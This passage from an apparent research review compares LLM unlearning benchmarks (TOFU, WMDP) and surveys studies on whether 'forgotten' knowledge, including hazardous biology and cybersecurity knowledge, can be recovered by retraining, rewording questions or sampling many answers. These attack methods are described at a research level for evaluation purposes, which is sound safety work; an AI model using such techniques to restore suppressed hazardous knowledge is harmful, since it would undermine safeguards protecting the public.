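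The bound is positive only if the required fall in the target score, $\gamma$, is greater than $2K\varepsilon_0/\mu$. With $K = 10$, $\mu = 4$ and $\varepsilon_0 = 0.1$, this threshold is 0.5. If the score must fall by 1, the harm to retention is at least 0.01. If it must fall by only 0.4, the bound is −0.0008, which doesn't rule out forgetting without harming retention. Chew and colleagues assume that the required fall is above the threshold, and they don't estimate the three constants for a real model.

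The first half is true but has little to do with TOFU. A developer who still has the weights from before fine-tuning doesn't need an unlearning method. Going back to them would also erase all 200 invented authors, when the task is to forget at most 20 and keep the rest. TOFU's utility score counts the loss of the other authors, but the proposition doesn't, because it measures damage relative to $w_0$, which was never trained on any of them.

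A deeper problem with the second half is that its proof never uses the fact that the model learned the target in pretraining. The proof needs only a starting model that knows the target and satisfies the assumptions. If the fine-tuned model satisfies them too, the same proof gives a positive cost for forgetting an invented author. Much of the contrast between the two halves therefore comes from measuring from different starting points.

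The result also depends heavily on the assumption about $\mu$, which requires the penalty to apply in every direction in which the weights could move. A large network has billions of weights, and there are probably many ways to change them that barely affect its other answers. In those directions $\mu$ is close to zero, which makes the threshold for $\gamma$ very high. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is strong and call the result conditional. The result states the critics' idea of entanglement precisely, but it can't be evidence for entanglement because it assumes it.

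### Whether the ranking of methods changes

TOFU's absolute scores may be too optimistic, and its ranking of methods may not hold for pretrained knowledge either. *Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found signs that rankings differ between fictitious and pretrained knowledge. The paper tested knowledge-editing methods, which usually replace an outdated fact with a new one, by having them replace the correct answer with a refusal such as "I don't know". One of these methods, AlphaEdit, restricts its changes to directions that should leave other knowledge alone, whereas Proposition 1 assumes that no such directions exist. Another, WISE, keeps its edits in a side memory.

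The experiments used TOFU's general questions about the real world, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, for pretrained knowledge, and PISTOL, a set of invented sales and employment contracts, for fine-tuned knowledge. The scores below combine forgetting and retention. A perfect score is 2, and a model that has forgotten nothing or everything scores about 1.

| Method | Real facts, Llama-2-7B | Real facts, Mistral-7B | Invented contracts, Llama-2-7B | Invented contracts, Mistral-7B |
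|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 1.32 | 1.52 | 1.55 | 1.54 |
| WISE | 1.48 | 1.08 | 1.26 | 1.31 |
| AlphaEdit | 1.61 | 1.40 | 1.20 | 1.07 |

Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that editing methods outperform basic unlearning methods on pretrained knowledge, and that the reverse is true on fine-tuned knowledge. The finding on fine-tuned knowledge holds for both models. The finding on pretrained knowledge holds for Llama, but on Mistral, gradient difference, a basic unlearning method, beat both editing methods on real facts too. The two sets of facts also differ in ways other than when the model learned them. Contracts of the same type are probably far more alike than trivia questions are, which would make it harder to edit one without affecting the others.

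GEMMU appears to show another reversal, this time in how methods rank. MANU, a method that removes selected neurons, beat gradient difference on an earlier benchmark of fictitious people. On GEMMU's real concepts, gradient difference came first on one model and second on the other, while MANU came sixth and fifth. But the earlier benchmark used the same settings for every method and GEMMU tuned each one, so tuning could have changed the order even if pretraining had no effect.

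Neither comparison includes hazardous knowledge. Testing that requires running the same methods on both TOFU and WMDP. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026) did this in *Forget What Comes Next*, testing seven methods on eight benchmarks with about 2,400 settings in total. They scored each method on its whole trade-off between forgetting and usefulness, where 1 is ideal. Their own method, PINT, trains a model so that its internal state on forget-set text reveals as little as possible about the next word. PINT averaged 0.95, and no other method averaged more than 0.90. On six of the eight benchmarks, PINT was the best or within 1% of the best.

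It seems that one method can stay near the top on very different kinds of knowledge. *Distinguishable Deletion* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that a method called EUA beats earlier ones across TOFU, WMDP and MUSE, with average gains of about 25% on Llama models and 33% on Qwen models. Both results give some support for transfer, but in each case the winner is the researchers' own new method, and an average gain reveals little about whether the other methods keep their order.

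A correlation between the two rankings would answer this more directly. In their main results, Shkabrii and colleagues rank the methods within each benchmark but don't calculate that correlation. It would also be hard to interpret, because they used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for TOFU and the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr for WMDP, and changing the model can by itself change a ranking. In GEMMU, the rank correlation between the two models is 0.75 on the same real concepts, and KL minimisation comes third on one model and seventh on the other. With only seven methods, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.79 to pass the usual 0.05 significance test.

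RMU's conflicting results on TOFU suggest that there may not be a single TOFU ranking to compare with. The ranking also depends on how researchers define utility. Shkabrii and colleagues found that NPO and UNDIAL could beat the original model on TOFU's utility test, since that test includes retain-set answers on which the two methods train. The researchers therefore cap such scores at the original model's level. WMDP experiments usually measure utility with MMLU, where extra training on the retain set offers no such advantage.

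### Frequency, wording and the forget set

Real and invented facts differ in how often the model has seen them, as well as in when it learned them. The direct comparisons widen the difference in frequency by choosing real people whom the model knows well and who probably appear in many training documents. *PULSE* kept only the 45 of 153 celebrities on whom the model was most accurate, and Ma and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly. Neither experiment varies how often a person appears, and Hubble, which did plant facts in pretraining, tested unlearning only on items repeated 256 times. A hazardous technique that appears in only a handful of papers might therefore respond to unlearning more like a fictitious TOFU author than like a celebrity.

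The way the training text presents a fact affects unlearning even when every fact is invented. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, fine-tuned models on facts about fictitious people and changed only the presentation. When each paragraph mixed facts to forget with facts to keep, the unlearning methods tended to remove both at about the same rate. When the researchers instead chose whole people to forget, so that no paragraph contained both kinds of fact, the trade-off between forgetting and retention improved in all 18 comparisons. It also improved in all 12 comparisons where they kept the mixed paragraphs but gave every fact its own sentence.

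This entanglement arose without any pretraining, which suggests that part of the difficulty with real knowledge comes from how people write, since a virology paper may describe a dangerous step and a routine one in the same paragraph. The result also shows that researchers can make fictitious tests harder. Shkabrii and colleagues did so by teaching a model the occupations and university majors of 1,024 invented people, then trying to remove only the occupations of 256 of them. RMU removed the occupations, but accuracy on the same people's majors fell from 99% to 19%, while PINT kept it at 97%.

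However, Wu and colleagues also found that facts a model had learned in three different wordings were at least as easy to unlearn as facts learned in only one, in 44 of 48 comparisons. Pretraining text usually states an important fact in many ways, so in this respect real knowledge could be easier to remove than TOFU's. Wu and colleagues expect their findings to extend to pretraining but haven't tested that.

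The completeness of the forget set is probably the most important of these rival explanations. Chen and colleagues attribute TOFU's better results to it, and point out that real applications rarely have a complete forget set.

Ma and colleagues tested whether unlearning is harder when the forget set is incomplete. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on TOFU and tried to remove one author at a time, using either the 20 original question-answer pairs or 20 pairs the model had written about that author. With the original pairs, NPO cut the average probability of the correct answers from 0.99 to 0.03. With the model's own pairs, it cut the probability only to 0.51, and forget quality was 0.09 instead of 0.53. Both runs targeted the same invented facts, learned in fine-tuning, so pretraining can't explain the difference. WMDP's forget set is also incomplete, so TOFU results would probably overstate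 how well unlearning removes hazardous knowledge even if pretrained and fine-tuned facts were equally easy to remove.

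## Whether the removed knowledge can be recovered

After unlearning, a model can stop answering questions about a virus because it no longer has the knowledge, or because the knowledge is only harder to reach. Ordinary test scores look the same in both cases. The difference matters a great deal if someone can retrain the model, but little if they only ask it direct questions. If invented facts tend to disappear while real ones stay in the weights, success on TOFU will mislead a developer who plans to publish a model's weights.

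### What it means to remove a fact

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition. Their example is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. The true answer is 1948, but imagine a world in which it was 1949 and the model learned that instead. If unlearning fully removes the fact, the final weights shouldn't differ in any predictable way between the two worlds. Let $Y$ be the answer, $\theta$ the weights after training and $U$ the unlearning method. The method removes the fact if and only if

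$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Someone with full access to the weights would then still have to toss a coin between 1948 and 1949. The definition applies only to answers that nobody could work out from other knowledge.

A retain model meets this standard for such facts because it was never trained on the answers. TOFU's forget quality compares only the probabilities that two models assign to various answers, so a model can pass while its weights still hold the facts.

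Nobody can calculate this mutual information for a real language model, so researchers look for indirect evidence. The results published with the first release of WMDP were mixed. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the correct answers from the unlearned model's activations. The classifiers did only slightly better than chance, so Li and colleagues concluded that their method did more than hide the knowledge superficially. But when they retrained an unlearned model on cybersecurity text, its WMDP score recovered. Several attack studies that Deeb and Roger review also extracted supposedly unlearned answers from models.

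### Retraining on some facts and testing others

A simple relearning test retrains a model on the facts it lost, which may just teach it those facts again. Deeb and Roger avoid this by splitting the forget set into two groups of independent facts, T and V. They unlearn both groups, retrain the model on T alone, and then test it on V, a method they call retraining on T (RTT). For example, a model can't infer when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain from the year Pac-Man came out. If retraining on the Pac-Man date also restores the Juan Carlos date, the model's weights probably still contained it after unlearning.

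They summarise the result as a recovery rate:

$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after RTT}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after RTT}}$$

Suppose the original model gets 64% of V right after RTT and the unlearned model gets 58%. The recovery rate is 58/64, or about 91%. A model with none of this knowledge would still get 25% of four-option questions right by guessing, for a recovery rate of 39%. This baseline falls as the original model's accuracy rises.

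Deeb and Roger ran the test on Llama 3 8B with four sets of facts. The model had learned three of them in pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions, and a filtered version of WMDP. Because some WMDP questions draw on the same information, they used a very strict filter that kept only 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions. Most of the questions it removed did not actually overlap with others. The fourth set, Random Birthdays, was inspired by TOFU and consists of randomly generated names and birth years, which they taught the model by fine-tuning. They tested gradient difference, RMU, and a method that trains the model on random incorrect answers. In the main comparison, they allowed each method to lower accuracy on the retain set by at most 5%.

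For all three sets of pretrained facts, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. In the example above, a rate of 88% would mean a score of about 56%, or four-fifths of the original model's lead over guessing. Accuracy on the event dates was still high after RTT even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%.

On the birthdays, the recovery rate was under 35% with gradient difference and with random incorrect answers. Guessing alone gives a rate of about 25%, because a model that has learned the birthdays answers nearly every question correctly. Deeb and Roger also ran RTT on a model that had never seen the birthdays, and its best score was 31.2%. RTT therefore recovered almost none of the removed knowledge.

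RMU's recovery rate was also high on the birthdays, probably because RMU can disturb activations without erasing anything. A developer who ran RTT on invented facts would see that RMU leaves knowledge recoverable, but would mistakenly conclude that gradient difference can be trusted to remove real knowledge.

### How far to trust the contrast

This is the most direct evidence that fictitious tests overstate removal, because it uses the same methods on the same model and includes hazardous knowledge. But it includes only one fine-tuned dataset. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse, and they leave it to others to test how general the result is. The birthdays were also the only facts whose independence they could check directly, since no version of Llama 3 lacks the pretrained facts. Links between questions that their filter missed might explain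 some of the recovery on WMDP, but probably not most of it.

The result was also sensitive to a small mistake in the dataset. The first version of Random Birthdays accidentally listed some names more than once, with different birthdays, and RTT recovered the information on that version. Deeb and Roger found the duplicates after a reviewer's question. Once they replaced them, RTT no longer recovered the information.

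Another possible explanation is that RTT doesn't work on invented facts. To test this, Deeb and Roger built a model that they knew would still contain such facts after unlearning. They taught it the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then ran unlearning on only the second half, which left the layers that had learned the facts unchanged. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 35%, and RTT quickly raised it to 83%. RTT can therefore recover invented facts that are still in the weights, which makes the low recovery in the main experiment better evidence of removal.

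If RTT fails to recover facts, that doesn't prove they were removed. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not uncover the others. RTT also can't easily test skills, because nobody can divide the ability to write code into independent facts. Deeb and Roger therefore filtered skill-based questions out of WMDP, but an attacker may need those skills as much as the facts.

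### A partial replication

Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, ran RTT on the same four datasets while testing their own method, KUnBR. After a first round of unlearning, KUnBR finds the groups of layers that respond most strongly to the forget set. It then puts each group into a copy of the original model and unlearns again there, so that changes in other layers can't mask the knowledge that remains. The table shows the percentage accuracy of Llama 3 8B after unlearning and then after RTT.

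| Method | Invented birthdays | Filtered WMDP |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.3 | 65.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 23.5 → 87.2 | 29.2 → 66.8 |
| Gradient difference | 64.9 → 80.2 | 30.5 → 62.4 |
| Random incorrect answers | 61.7 → 73.8 | 26.2 → 52.2 |
| RMU | 36.3 → 88.5 | 29.9 → 64.9 |
| NPO | 71.3 → 78.3 | 35.6 → 58.4 |
| KUnBR | 36.9 → 43.9 | 29.2 → 38.8 |

The results in the WMDP column are consistent with Deeb and Roger's conclusion, but those in the birthdays column partly conflict with it. Gradient difference and random incorrect answers left accuracy above 60% before any retraining, so these runs don't show whether thorough unlearning would have removed the facts. Gradient ascent lowered accuracy to chance, but RTT restored it to 87.2%, which is evidence against the claim that invented facts are easy to remove.

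On Zephyr-7B, the results were closer to the original finding. After gradient difference and RTT, accuracy on the birthdays was 46.5%, against 96.1% for the original model. On WMDP it was 52.2%, against 59.2%. The two datasets can be compared by dividing each model's lead over guessing after RTT by the original model's lead. This ratio was higher on WMDP than on the birthdays in all 11 comparisons across the two models, though sometimes by a tiny margin. Real knowledge seems to survive unlearning better, but the gap varies a lot with the model and how researchers run each method.

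Guo and colleagues define recovery as accuracy after RTT minus accuracy before it, which can make a method that removes little knowledge look resistant. NPO and KUnBR both have a recovery of 7.0 points on the birthday questions, but the NPO model still answers 78.3% of them correctly. By final accuracy, KUnBR is clearly the most resistant method on Llama. It was less resistant on Zephyr, where its WMDP score rose from 23.6% to 42.7%, regaining about half of the original model's margin above chance.

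### Why neither benchmark measures removal

The studies so far treat WMDP as the more realistic test, but its standard score, like TOFU's, measures only how a model answers a fixed set of questions. In *Position*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% tested models on separate forget and retain questions. TOFU and WMDP alone appeared in 31% of the papers.

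Thaker and colleagues show that a good unlearning score is possible without changing the model. Their filter searches each TOFU question and answer for the name of an author in the forget set and replaces the answer with an apology if it finds one. It blocked at least 99.7% of the forget-set questions and none of the others. The filter doesn't meet TOFU's own standard, because a retain model wouldn't output a fixed apology, but many papers rely on simpler scores.

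They then made harmless changes to the questions. On TOFU, they asked about a forgotten author and a retained author together. A retain model gets the question about the forgotten author wrong and the other right. A model trained to refuse questions about forgotten authors tended to refuse both. ECO, which uses a classifier to recognise forget-set questions, sometimes failed to block the forgotten author's question and answered both correctly. Gradient ascent handled the pairs more consistently but did more damage to the model's answers in general.

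On WMDP, they changed the questions meant to test retained knowledge, replacing one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2". This shouldn't make a question harder, and the original Zephyr-7B generally did better with it. After RMU, the same change cut accuracy across MMLU by 28 percentage points. This shows damage to knowledge the model was meant to keep, rather than recovery of what was removed. It also suggests that a model trained with RMU reacts to words associated with the forget set, whatever the question is about.

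Li and colleagues warned that relying on WMDP alone could create a "false sense of model safety". A model that has memorised a fact from a paper may do as well on a multiple-choice question as one that understands the biology. The questions also don't test whether a model would give useful and timely help to someone planning an attack. They cover a fixed list of topics, while the threats keep changing.

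Multiple-choice scores can mislead in the other direction too. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Leak@k* that a model may choose the wrong option and still reveal hazardous information in its explanation. They found that a model unlearned with NPO scored about 26% on WMDP's biology questions, close to chance. When they added "I don't know" as a fifth option, the model chose it more than 90% of the time, and without any options it produced gibberish. The low score is therefore weak evidence of how much hazardous knowledge the model retains.

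Recovery also weakens the argument that low WMDP scores are more informative than high ones, since an unlearned model may score low only because the method has suppressed the answers.

### Sentence form

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found that some forgotten TOFU facts return because of how TOFU words them. They made Llama-2-7B forget ten authors, then retrained it on one of two sets of questions and tested whether it could give the authors' full names again. One set covered the same authors but left out the questions about their names. The other asked for different authors' names in the same kind of sentence. The second set brought back far more of the forgotten names with all three unlearning methods they tested.

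Their explanation is that TOFU repeats the same phrasing so often that unlearning mostly suppresses the phrasing and leaves much of the name intact. Retraining on similar sentences restores the phrasing and with it the name. When Yoon and colleagues reworded the forget-set questions in many ways before running gradient ascent, the names stayed forgotten after enough unlearning. The model also kept more of its knowledge of other authors, with an average score of 0.31 instead of 0.16.

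Like the birthdays, these are invented facts that the model learned by fine-tuning, so unlearning doesn't always remove such facts. Wording may explain part of the disagreement, because Deeb and Roger unlearned each fact in several phrasings, which resembles the remedy that Yoon and colleagues propose. But wording can't explain why the birthdays disappeared and the pretrained facts didn't, because Deeb and Roger used several phrasings for both.

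### Asking many times

Someone without access to the weights can still ask the same question repeatedly. Chen and colleagues did this with 50 answers per question, and Reisizadeh and colleagues added a comparison with a retain model. For each TOFU question, Reisizadeh's group scored an answer 1 if it implied the correct answer and 0 if it didn't, then kept the highest score among several answers. The table shows the average of these highest scores for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, with answers sampled at high randomness.

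| Model | One answer | Best of 128 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.886 |
| Retain model | 0.169 | 0.622 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.041 |

NPO's score and the retain model's score both rise steeply as more answers are sampled. Reisizadeh and colleagues treat NPO's rise as leakage, but the retain model never saw the facts, so much of the increase must come from lucky guesses or overly lenient scoring. The remaining gap still matters, because NPO closes about two-thirds of the distance between the original model and the retain model with one answer, but only about half with 128.

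RULE, their own method, repeatedly samples answers during unlearning and adds to the forget set any that leak the removed knowledge. Its score is close to zero, far below the retain model's, so it avoids even the correct guesses that a model without the knowledge would make. That may be desirable for dangerous knowledge, but TOFU's ideal is to match the retain model.

On WMDP, RMU's score also rose with repeated sampling. The multiple-choice result is hard to interpret because eight random picks from four options include the right one 90% of the time. Reisizadeh and colleagues saw a similar rise when the model wrote free answers and another language model judged them, which is better evidence of leakage. But WMDP has no retain model, so they couldn't measure how much of the rise came from guessing.

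### When slower recovery might be enough

Unlearning could still be useful if recovering the knowledge takes enough effort. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may not require complete removal, but they worry that the difficulty of recovery is hard to measure, since a model that resists every known attack may fail against a new one.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, tested how well earlier methods resist relearning on WMDP's biology questions. The methods included RMU, NPO and several designed to withstand retraining, but not KUnBR. All the models started with scores between 20% and 34% and eventually reached 60% accuracy.

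Unlike RTT, this test doesn't separate recovery from new learning. The original Llama model started at only 48%, so the retraining must have taught it something, or at least improved how it answers. A model whose developers had filtered its pretraining data also reached 60%. It started at 41%, which suggests a model can score well above chance without having seen the most dangerous material.

The filtered model gives a rough standard for how slow relearning needs to be. If restoring an unlearned model's knowledge takes as much work as teaching a model that never had it, unlearning has done about all it can. The unlearned models generally reached 60% much sooner than the filtered model, so they fell short of this standard. The comparison is imprecise because the filtered model had a different starting point.

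Rosati and colleagues also developed a way to make retraining much slower, and it held up in their standard tests. They then proved that a skilled attacker can undo a broad class of such defences, including theirs, with an amount of work that grows in proportion to the model's size. They therefore distinguish accidental misuse, which slower retraining can help prevent, from attacks by determined people with varying skills and budgets.

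Imperfect unlearning is less risky when a company keeps its model's weights private. Li and colleagues propose giving ordinary users the unlearned model and reserving the original for approved researchers. Users who can't retrain the model can't make it relearn the removed knowledge, although they can still reword a question or ask it many times. If the company lets customers fine-tune the model, relearning becomes a risk again, but the company can refuse suspicious fine-tuning requests.
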